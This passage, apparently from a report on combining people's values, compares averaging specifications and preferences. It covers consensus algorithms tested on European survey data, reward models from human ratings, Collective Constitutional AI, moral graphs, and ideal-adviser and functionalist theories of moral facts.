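The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether internal conflict is bad. One critic replied that he likes his bread both large and cheap. Large loaves cost more, so these values clash. By Goetz's measure, he would be better off if he stopped caring about price, but a sensible shopper keeps both values and looks for the best trade-off.

Goetz answered that he was thinking of moral rules, which often can't be traded off smoothly. His example was a man who tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who turns the other cheek. Goetz has a point, since shooting at half one's enemies isn't a good compromise in the way that buying a medium-sized loaf is. But a ministry that averages specifications is more like the shopper. It has to weigh autonomy against saving lives because the two conflict, and it needs only a total score for each law. Goetz's worry applies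 better to averages that people must follow or explain as rules, such as a law that permits four of Rossi's six reasons for an abortion.

By Goetz's measure, strongly holding two values that always recommend the same thing also lowers a person's conflict. Another critic pointed out that such a person might as well delete one of the two. Yet by this measure, the person would do better to keep both, or even to list one value under two names. As with the ministry's questionnaire, the result depends on how someone divides up the list of values.

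Harmony among a person's values can also come from bias. Some people think abortion is terrible for the fetus and that banning it would be no great hardship for women. Others think the reverse on both points. Each group's values are in harmony, but averaging them produces a value system with an internal conflict, in which abortion is bad for the fetus and a ban is bad for women. This may well be more accurate than either group's view, because people who favour a conclusion tend to see every consideration as supporting it, and averaging would remove some of that bias.

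Even if conflict is bad, avoiding it isn't the only aim. On Goetz's premise, we should expect less conflict from adopting one random citizen's values than from averaging everyone's, but adopting one citizen's values would ignore everybody else.

### Finding a consensus by distance

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that combines value systems using each person's specifications and preferences. Specifications are judgements of how far performing or not performing an action promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to +1. For example, people from some cultures judge that wearing black to a funeral promotes respect, while people from others favour white. Preferences are how strongly the person prefers each value to each other value, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference, and they serve as weights.

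For each judgement, the algorithm looks for the consensus x that minimises

w₁|x − x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x − x₂|ᵖ + … + wₙ|x − xₙ|ᵖ,

where x₁ to xₙ are people's own answers, w₁ to wₙ are how much influence each person has, and p is an exponent of at least 1. It then does the same for the preferences between values. Because it combines the two separately, it is a form of averaging specifications.

The exponent determines what kind of average comes out. Suppose three people with equal influence score an action 0, 0.9 and 0.9 for autonomy.

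| p | Consensus | Total distance from the three answers | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| Tending to infinity | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

With p = 1, moving the consensus down from 0.9 would bring it closer to one person and further from two, so it stays at the median. With p = 2, the consensus is the mean. As p grows, the largest distance matters more, until the consensus is halfway between the two extreme answers. The number of people at each extreme then makes no difference. If a hundred people said 0.9 and one said 0, the mean would be 0.89, but the halfway point would still be 0.45.

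Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, and associate the second with Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Neither name fits very well. A preference utilitarian lets one strong preference outweigh two weak ones, but p = 1 gives a median, which ignores strength. Setting p = ∞ minimizes the distance to the person furthest from the consensus, but that person needn't be badly off in any other way and might be a wealthy landowner.

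A high p also rewards exaggeration more than the mean does. If the person who said 0 says −1 instead, the mean falls by 0.33 and the halfway point by 0.5.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, advise on when to use each exponent. They discuss participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. A high p could help people who need ramps instead of stairs but may be too few to win a vote. They suggest p = 1 if a small group only wants to wreck the process. Both aims are reasonable, but an official who identifies the outliers before choosing p has already decided whose views should count.

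### Thirty-four European countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the algorithm on survey data from the European Values Study. They treated each of 34 countries as one person with two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and considered two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. They measured a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its people who said religion was important in their lives. They based each country's judgements of the actions on its people's answers about whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. Religious people's answers were used for the judgements under religiosity, and other people's answers for those under permissiveness.

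The table gives some of the consensus results. The last two columns combine them into one score for each action, using the preferences between values as weights.

| Countries' influence | p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | +0.16 |
| Equal | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| By population | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

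Divorce gets a positive score every time, but the score for adoption depends on the settings. It is positive only when countries are weighted by population and p is 1, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain then have more influence. With p = ∞, population makes no difference, and the preference of 0.58 is exactly halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. The other 32 countries' preferences could therefore change considerably without affecting it.

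Lera-Leri and colleagues also look for a *transition point*, the exponent whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian result (p = 1) and the egalitarian result (p = ∞). This point differs between judgements and preferences. When countries are weighted by population, an exponent of 2.5 gives a consensus closer to the egalitarian result for judgements but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for preferences. An official who wants the same balance in both may therefore need a different exponent for each.

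They present the study only as an illustration, and its data don't really measure specifications. A religious woman may say that same-sex couples make good parents, and also think that her religion forbids them to adopt. The study would record her as thinking that religiosity favours adoption, because nobody asked her what religiosity requires. If we multiply each country's judgements by its preferences and add up the products, we just get back the country's average answer to the survey question.

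We can still compare the two methods on real data by using the published figures. If every country counts equally and we use means throughout, averaging specifications gives adoption a score of −0.135, and averaging the countries' overall preferences gives −0.128. The scores are close, even though the countries disagree a great deal, because two covariances nearly cancel. More religious countries judge adoption more harshly under religiosity, so the covariance for that value is −0.055. They also judge it more harshly under permissiveness, but they give that value less weight, so its covariance is +0.062. In the blood-donation example, nothing offset the covariance on autonomy.

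*Aggregating value systems for decision support*, a later paper by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), lets value systems vary with context, because someone who usually puts freedom above safety may do the opposite in a pandemic. It adds data from a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents about energy policy in 2020. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drew up six options, and each participant divided 100 points among them. Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated each participant's values from the consultation data. They also measured what the majority gives up when a higher exponent moves the consensus towards a minority.

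### Opposite readings of one value

Suppose two people both put security first. One thinks it requires letting people carry guns to protect themselves, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If the first scores carrying guns +1 for security and the second scores it −1, the mean is 0. Security is still the group's most important value, but it no longer has any bearing on guns. Abia and colleagues use this case to show that a value may rank first in a consensus under an interpretation that nobody accepts.

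Abia and colleagues recommend averaging people's own interpretations only when these are fairly similar. If people hold opposite views, everybody should use one fixed interpretation, and only the preferences between values should differ. But somebody has to choose that interpretation, and deciding whether guns promote security settles most of the argument about them. They also suggest leaving out any value on which interpretations differ too widely, or splitting security into "public security" and "private security". This makes the disagreement clearer but may introduce splitting bias.

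Another of their ideas, *minimal decision divergence*, is to find the value system whose ranking of actions is closest to people's own rankings, instead of averaging the parts of their value systems. This is close to averaging preferences, but it keeps the values as an explanation of the result.

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) divide a population into several groups, each with its own agreement, instead of seeking a single consensus. Each person states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. The algorithm links people whose value systems are close enough, moves them towards each other step by step, and breaks a link when an agreement would take someone past their limit.

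Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much higher individual utilities on the Dutch and European data than earlier methods gave. This is to be expected because they define utility as closeness to one's own value system, and several agreements can be closer to people than one can. The approach suits choices that groups can make separately, but a country that has to pass or reject one law on blood donation still needs a way to choose between the groups.

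Their definition of utility also gives people more say over the values they care about. It divides the gap between the group's score and a person's score by one minus that person's weight on the value, then squares the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla formed one group, Ana's reading of autonomy would count about twelve times as much as Ben's, and the group's score for the law on autonomy would be −0.87 instead of −0.4. With the same mean weights as before, the law would get −0.17 and fail, as it did when the ministry averaged preferences.

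*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also divides a society into groups, but assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in their priorities. That assumption may be reasonable for the cost or speed of a journey, but it is much less reasonable for security or bodily autonomy.

### Does agreement grow with abstraction?

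People who can't agree on what a value requires may still agree on something more general. For example, a woman might love pizza and hate seafood so much that she would rather it didn't exist, while a man has the opposite tastes. Their ideal worlds are incompatible, but both would be fairly happy in a world where everyone can eat food they find tasty. Perhaps the same is true of our other preferences, and at a high enough level of abstraction nearly all of us want the same thing, such as human flourishing. One argument for this is that abstract descriptions leave out detail, so there is less to disagree about.

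Suppose the two must choose one of six towns to live in. One town has only pizza restaurants, one has only seafood restaurants and one has both. The other three have hardly any food, and both people rank them far below the rest. She ranks the pizza town first, and he ranks the seafood town first. If we describe the towns only by whether they have plenty of food, the two people have identical preferences.

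The obvious reply is that people who agree on a town with "plenty of food" still have to choose among the three towns that have it, and they disagree again when they compare them. Similarly, nearly everyone would agree to make the world good rather than bad, but they can't use that agreement to choose an action until they say which worlds are good.

A defender can answer that any of the three towns would be good enough for both, so even a random choice among them would be better than going hungry. That is true if the woman can put up with seafood restaurants, but not if living among them would be almost as bad for her as going hungry. Whether a shared abstraction is enough depends on how much people care about the details it leaves out. Ana and Ben both think the state should respect people's bodies, which rules out taking a kidney by force but doesn't determine whether the ministry should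 pass the blood-donation law.

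## AI systems: preference ratings, public constitutions and moral graphs

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide what counts as a good answer, even when users would disagree. Researchers have tried letting the public decide by comparing pairs of answers, voting on written principles, or explaining in an interview what they would pay attention to if they were answering.

### Rating pairs of answers

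The usual method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see a question and two answers, and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers without writing too differently from before.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r and s, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

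1 / (1 + e^−(r − s)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a standard they all share. If raters disagree because they have different values, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote.

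The survey includes a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model is equivalent to a vote that ranks answers by their *Borda score*. An answer's Borda score is how often a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness asks a chatbot whether to refuse a blood transfusion. Answer A supports refusing it, answer B explains the risks and leaves the decision to her, and answer C urges her to accept it. Seven of ten raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A.

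| Answer | Borda score | Borda score after adding a paraphrase of C |
|---|---|---|
| A: supports the refusal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B: explains the risks | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| C: urges her to accept | 0.15 | 0.27 |

At first A wins. But if the engineers add a second version of C with the sentences in a different order, B overtakes A because every rater prefers B to both versions of C, even though seven of the ten raters still prefer A to B. The ministry had the same problem when an official added a kidney law that nobody wanted. This matters in practice for chatbots because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-copies less weight, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

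The Borda rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be good for a question about blood transfusions, though critics complain that the rule favours bland answers.

### What the comparisons leave out

A rater who picks an answer doesn't say how much better it is. In the earlier example, the patient (+10), her friend (+1), two nurses (−1 each) and her brother (−2) together favoured honouring the refusal. Suppose they now act as raters and choose between an answer that supports the refusal and one that opposes it. Suppose also that one unit of utility equals one unit of score in the formula. The patient picks the supportive answer almost every time, and a stronger preference could barely raise that rate. The friend picks it 73% of the time, each nurse 27% and the brother 12%. The average is 48%, so the reward model scores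 the opposing answer higher.

This method is therefore closer to a majority vote than to the sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Better statistics won't fully solve the problem, because two groups of raters can make the same choices at the same rates and still have different total utilities. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one would reveal much more about how preferences vary.

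They also describe a method that doesn't use scores, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. It trains the chatbot so that no other chatbot's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the chatbot gives each of the three answers some of the time. When each rater makes only one comparison, the method's worst-case loss of total utility is about as small as any method can achieve.

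Another problem is that real reward models don't have a separate score for every answer. They must also score answers that nobody has rated, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. A chatbot trained on preferences may therefore violate the Pareto principle, although respecting it was supposed to be an advantage of averaging preferences.

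It is also doubtful whether the ratings are preferences in this report's sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would like to receive. A rater who calls an answer harmful is saying what harmlessness requires in that case. The reward model then averages specifications of harmlessness, using the same mathematics that would average preferences if raters were asked "Which is better overall?" If the question is about harmlessness, it is less clearly a fault that the patient's strong feelings count for so little.

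### A constitution from the public

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic has used to train its Claude chatbots, replaces many of the human comparisons with comparisons by a language model. The model picks the better of two answers by following a list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

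In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for principles instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had all heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. They could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more.
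3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything off the topic, which left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This meant a cutoff of 0.723.
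6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the shares protects a group from being outvoted. If 95% of one group and 60% of another group half its size agree with a statement, it scores 0.57 and fails, even though 83% of all participants agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls the process a kind of majority rule, and that description is accurate for people whose views don't define a group. A statement that 14% of each group rejects scores 0.74 and gets in.

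Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described what a chatbot should do more often than what it should avoid.

The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well at language and mathematics as the other model, and showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined to answer questions of political opinion more often, apparently because participants had asked for a chatbot that keeps its opinions to itself rather than one that shares theirs. Its responses were two to three percentage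 points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

### Who specified the principles?

Two participants who vote for "AI should be respectful" may disagree about what respect requires. When the Jehovah's Witness asks about blood transfusions, one might think it respectful to help her write down her refusal, and the other to tell her frankly that she could die. The votes didn't specify what respect requires, so a language model did when it chose the most respectful answer during training.

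The model also determined how much weight each principle got. Huang and colleagues say that they included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. They add that choosing these trade-offs needs much more human input. They could have given the more popular principles more influence over training, but popularity isn't the same as importance. Nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should be friendly without thinking that friendliness matters more than honesty.

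The division of labour resembles Oregon's second attempt, in which the public named values and eleven commissioners specified and weighted them. But the commissioners had to defend their scores to one another, and nobody had a similar discussion with the language model. Huang and colleagues did merge duplicates so that an idea wouldn't gain influence by appearing several times, a problem that affected the ministry's questionnaire. In Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, the word "harmless" appears six times.

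They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, only signs that its behaviour had changed in the expected direction. *C3AI* (2025) said researchers had still not investigated this. It also cites earlier work in which specific principles controlled detailed behaviour better than general ones. So a public that wanted more control could vote on more specific principles, though people would probably agree on fewer of them.

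Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that this kind of voting rewards vagueness. One statement people agreed on was "The AI should always do the right thing". People who disagree about almost everything can vote for that, because it doesn't specify what the right thing is.

### The moral graph

Their alternative starts with a different definition of values. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. When choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, for example, you might look for one that is open and where you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because being open is a practical necessity.

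A *values card* lists the things a person pays attention to when acting on a value. Three people who all say they value honesty would have different cards if one pays attention to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand them, and the third to whether their words feel true to themselves. A card is closer to what this report calls a specification than to an abstract value.

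Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT:

- A girl who says she is Christian is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
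- Someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and turned their answers into cards describing their values. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves. Merging equivalent cards left 85 values.

Participants then linked the cards by judging stories GPT-4 wrote about people who moved from acting on one value to acting on another. They said whether the person had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it against something else that matters. For example, participants judged that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting a child's curiosity has become wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement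 and curiosity is a better way to reach it. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family life, because these aim at different things.

When a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another in some context, the researchers drew an arrow between them. The resulting *moral graph* had 100 arrows. The researchers then used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each context. A value gets credit for beating another value, and more credit if that other value has beaten others.

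Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want to average values, because an average would choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". But their method still aggregates people's judgements about which specification improves on which, because each arrow in the moral graph depends on a majority vote. As in averaging specifications, someone who cares intensely about a value gets no extra say, but a specification that few people start with can win if others recognise it as an improvement.

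### What the trial found

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The arrows formed only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the next.

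There was also a sign that relevant experience made a difference. In 60 of the interviews on abortion, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. Their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank order as the researchers included more people's judgements, whereas it slipped slightly by simple votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers one value on one question, and only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%) produced that card.

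The agreement on abortion covers only how a chatbot should talk to a girl who is deciding whether to have one. Two people who disagree about whether abortion should be legal could both want the chatbot to listen to her and avoid bullying her.

One published interview shows how the process can narrow a disagreement by changing the subject. The participant first said that abortion is murder and that the chatbot should tell the girl not to have one. Several questions later, she had a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow false religions. The interviewer replied that the card applied only to her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". Yet the study was meant to build a shared guide for a chatbot, and the card included neither her restriction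 nor her belief that the fetus has a soul. In the final graph, a card about personal growth through faith ranked above hers.

Klingefjord and colleagues see such interviews as a way to get past slogans and learn what people really care about. They may work that way for someone who repeats a slogan without having thought about it. But this woman had a definite view of what respect for life requires, and an accurate average of specifications would have to include it.

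The stories may also have influenced the results. The researchers designed them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the language model's biases could have swayed participants. A further study could measure how much of the agreement came from the stories by giving other participants equally persuasive ones in which the person's values change in the opposite direction.

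For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations on Polis with samples of 300 people. One repeated the question from *Collective Constitutional AI*, and the other used the abortion question. The people who made the moral graph rated their process higher than the Polis participants rated theirs, both for trust and for capturing what they cared about. But different people took part in each process, and the ratings measured how participants felt about their process, not how a chatbot would behave. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph.

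None of these studies applies all three methods to the same people and questions, so we can't tell from them which method represents a public best. Researchers could test this directly by training three chatbots on one group's views, one with each method, then showing members of the group the chatbots' answers to new questions without saying which chatbot wrote them. They would still have to choose how to ask members to judge the answers. "Which answer do you prefer?" might favour the chatbot trained on ratings, while "Which answer best respects the person's autonomy?" might favour one of the others.

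### Against aggregating preferences

Tan and colleagues think that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy people's aggregate preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that each person has a utility for every outcome, but people may be unable to compare some options.

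Tan and colleagues also accuse developers of confusing different kinds of preference. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers may show what would please the users, but not whether the company should build the chatbot. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A preference utilitarian can reply that the company asked the wrong question and left out the writers, whose potential losses it should have counted. Tan and colleagues allow that everyone might prefer the veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

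In another of their examples, raters judge whether messages are harmful. If most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, counting everyone's ratings equally will teach the chatbot that the trope is harmless. The developers could give more weight to the people such messages target, who probably know more about the harm. Defenders of idealised preferences can accept this, since they never wanted to count uninformed answers. The example is at least as much of a problem for averaging specifications, because most raters' understanding of "harmless" is itself mistaken.

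Idealising preferences helps less when a chatbot talks to someone for years and gradually changes what he wants. If he changed because he learned something, the developers can go by his better-informed preferences. If his preferences simply drifted, neither the old ones nor the new ones are better informed, and Tan and colleagues argue that we need some other standard to judge whether the chatbot helped or manipulated him.

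Their remaining objections are practical. No machine could work out how to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, no company has an incentive to build one that tried, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. A preference utilitarian can agree with all of this. As Tan and colleagues point out, a standard for judging outcomes differs from a procedure for making decisions, and people's preferences might be better satisfied if nobody built a machine to maximise them.

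They propose instead that each kind of AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Self-driving cars would obey traffic rules, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. They expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences. For cases where people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, or separate systems if nobody else is much affected. The first suggestion has the same weakness as idealised preferences, because somebody has to judge what people would accept. The second works for a chatbot's tone of voice, but not for a disagreement about whether it should help a patient refuse a blood transfusion for her child.

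In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's judgements can't replace weighing values against each other. They imagine a program that has to decide whether a social media site should remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Keeping it preserves a historical document and gives people access to an image in the public domain, but may harm the girl's dignity. If the program counts considerations, it keeps the photograph by two to one. If any serious objection is a veto, the program can neither keep nor remove the photograph, because removing it suppresses a historical document. The site could poll its users, but each would have to weigh dignity against history before answering, and the poll would record only their verdicts.

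## What each method says moral facts are

If the social media site polled its users about the photograph and followed the result, its managers could defend the decision in several ways. They might say that a poll is a fair way to settle a dispute. They might treat the result as evidence of what is right, because thousands of people are more likely to get a hard question right than a few managers. Or they might say that keeping the photograph is right because the average user favours it, and that there is nothing more to being right than that.

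Only the claim that users' votes make an answer right is a theory of moral facts. Managers who hold it can't say the poll gave the wrong answer unless someone miscounted. Managers who ran the poll to be fair can say this, because a fair poll can give a wrong answer, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Managers who ran it to get evidence about the right answer can say this too, and they also have a reason to give historians, or the woman in the photograph, more say than other users.

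### Reducing moral facts to other facts

Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, explains that a reduction identifies moral facts with facts we can state without moral words. For example, for something to be wrong might just be for people to generally disapprove of it, as water just is H₂O. Unlike identity, a reduction also has a direction. This one explains wrongness in terms of disapproval, not the other way around.

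A person can average preferences without reducing moral facts to preferences, as Hare did. He thought that moral judgements prescribe actions, and he rejected every attempt to define "good" in terms of what people want. If "good" meant "something we desire", he argued, we couldn't commend a thing we desire by calling it good, because we would only be repeating that we desire it.

Reductions are attractive partly because they explain why moral facts depend on other facts. If two hospitals treat two patients identically in identical circumstances, one can't be acting rightly and the other wrongly. That is easy to understand if moral facts are just facts about what people want. A philosopher who thinks moral facts are a separate kind of fact has to accept this dependence without explaining it.

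The best-known objection is G. E. Moore's *open-question argument*. Someone who knows that the average preference favours a law can still sensibly ask whether the law is right, but not whether the average preference favours it. So "right" and "favoured by the average preference" don't mean the same thing. Heathwood replies that the argument may prove too much. Philosophers gave up defining knowledge as justified true belief because they found counterexamples, not because people could sensibly ask whether justified true belief is knowledge. A reductionist can also accept that the two terms differ in meaning but hold that they refer to the same thing, as chemists discovered that "water" and "H₂O" do.

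### Advisers who know all the facts

Of the theories that reduce moral facts to other facts, *ideal-adviser theories* are the closest to averaging preferences. They identify moral facts with what certain people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) describes several. Roderick Firth holds that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Peter Railton holds that an act is wrong if we would disapprove of allowing it in our basic scheme of cooperation once we were fully informed and considered everyone's wellbeing impartially.

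These theories explain how people can be wrong about morality and still care about it. Ana may be mistaken about what she would want if she knew more. But if she believes that a calmer, better-informed version of herself would want her to give blood, that belief will tend to motivate her to do so.

Harsanyi added up what people want for themselves and left out their moral preferences. An ideal adviser's preferences are different because she has already taken up an impartial standpoint, and she may favour equality, liberty or the greatest total wellbeing. A reductionist who wanted to stay closer to Harsanyi could define the best option as the one with the highest total of idealised personal preferences. But that would make utilitarianism true by definition, whereas ideal-adviser theories leave the advisers to decide whether it is true.

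Adler's problem is that advisers may still disagree after learning all the facts. If they do, the theory needs a rule for turning their different rankings into moral facts.

The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people can't disagree in this way. He says a rational desire has a justification that other people could also recognise as one. If Ana and Ben have the same information and reason equally well, Ana can't regard her ranking as justified to Ben while he rejects it. Adler answers that this depends on what can count as a justification. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the values she grew up with, and accept that someone else's upbringing justifies his preference for modern art. An impartial adviser could likewise favour high taxes on the rich because equality fits her deepest values. The ordinary idea of rationality doesn't clearly rule this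 out.

Smith also suggests that if people wouldn't converge, there are no moral facts. Adler sees no reason to accept this, since many people recognize widespread moral disagreement and still think some moral claims are true.

### Adler's choice of rules

Suppose five ideal advisers compare three ways of collecting blood. Three of them rank voluntary donation first, then paid donation, then compulsory donation. The other two put paid donation first, then compulsory, then voluntary. The moral facts depend on the rule:

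| Rule | What is true about the three schemes |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Paid is better than compulsory. Voluntary is not better than, worse than or equal to either of them. |
| Majority vote | Voluntary is best and compulsory is worst. |
| Borda count (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | Paid is best with 7 points, voluntary has 6 and compulsory has 2. |
| Adding up strengths of preference | Paid is better than compulsory. Voluntary could come first, second or last. |

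Adler proves that the *Unanimity Rule* is the only one that meets four conditions when there are more than two options and the advisers might hold any combination of rankings:

- If every adviser prefers one option to another, it is better.
- If every adviser thinks one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
- It doesn't matter which adviser holds which ranking.
- How two options compare depends only on how the advisers rank those two.

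On this rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser thinks so. If two advisers rank a pair of options in opposite orders, neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Requiring only two votes out of three could make "better than" circular. For example, one adviser might rank the schemes voluntary, paid, compulsory, another might rank them paid, compulsory, voluntary, and a third might rank them compulsory, voluntary, paid. Then voluntary beats paid, paid beats compulsory, and compulsory beats voluntary, each by two to one.

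The Unanimity Rule requires rational people to agree before there is a moral fact, even though the theory lets them disagree about anything. Some moral facts remain. Adler doubts that any adviser would prefer a world where someone tortures ten babies to an otherwise identical world where nobody does. But on most questions that people argue about, a single dissenter in the whole population means that neither option is better. A health ministry that asked whether compulsory donation was better than voluntary donation would probably learn that it was neither better nor worse.

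Majority voting avoids the circle if the advisers' rankings are restricted in certain ways. For instance, it works if there is an odd number of advisers and the schemes can be arranged on one line so that each adviser likes a scheme less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. However, Adler also thinks that the same pattern of rankings should produce the same pattern of moral facts, whatever the options are. On that view, if the advisers could disagree in every possible way about even one set of three options, the Unanimity Rule must hold for every set of three.

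The Borda count gives up the condition that how two options compare depends only on how the advisers rank those two. If we remove compulsory donation from the list, voluntary donation beats paid donation by three points to two. So whether it is better to pay donors would depend on whether compulsion was also possible. Adler finds this odd. When a government compares a policy that makes people happier with one that makes them freer, we don't expect the answer to depend on whether it is also considering a health policy. But he allows that someone who thinks the Unanimity Rule leaves too many questions unanswered might accept this.

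Combining moral preferences counts as averaging, in the sense used for preference utilitarianism, only if it adds up their strengths, and Adler doubts that they have any. We readily say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but we don't say that he should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because it would bring him more moral satisfaction. Adler concludes that moral preferences probably have an order but no strength, in which case they have no mean.

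That seems hasty, because people do say that murder is much worse than shoplifting, not merely worse. But taking a mean also requires us to compare how much worse Ana thinks it is with how much worse Ben thinks it is, and we can learn little about that from ordinary moral talk.

### Moral functionalism

The reduction that fits averaging specifications starts from people's beliefs about what moral terms apply to. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call it *moral functionalism*. In their view, a moral term gets its meaning from its place in a network of shared beliefs, which they call folk morality. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide the network into three kinds of clause. They discuss words like "right" and "good", but we can extend their account to bodily autonomy:

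- *Input clauses* connect ordinary facts to moral terms. For example, taking a competent adult's kidney without her consent violates her bodily autonomy.
- *Internal role clauses* connect moral terms to each other. For example, violating someone's bodily autonomy is wrong unless there is a very strong justification.
- *Output clauses* connect moral beliefs to behaviour. For example, surgeons who believe that an operation would violate a patient's autonomy tend not to perform it.

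To find out what "violates bodily autonomy" refers to, we would go through these steps:

1. Join all the clauses into one long sentence.
2. Replace each moral term with a letter that stands for some property. The kidney clause becomes "taking a competent adult's kidney without her consent has property A", and the clause about wrongness becomes "whatever has A has W unless it also has J".
3. Look for a set of properties that would make the whole sentence true.
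4. Whatever property takes the place of A is the property of violating bodily autonomy.

In symbols, if T(x₁, …, xₙ) is the long sentence with its moral terms replaced, then

y violates bodily autonomy if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y has xₐ,

where xₐ takes the place of "violates bodily autonomy". The right-hand side contains no moral words, so this is a reduction.

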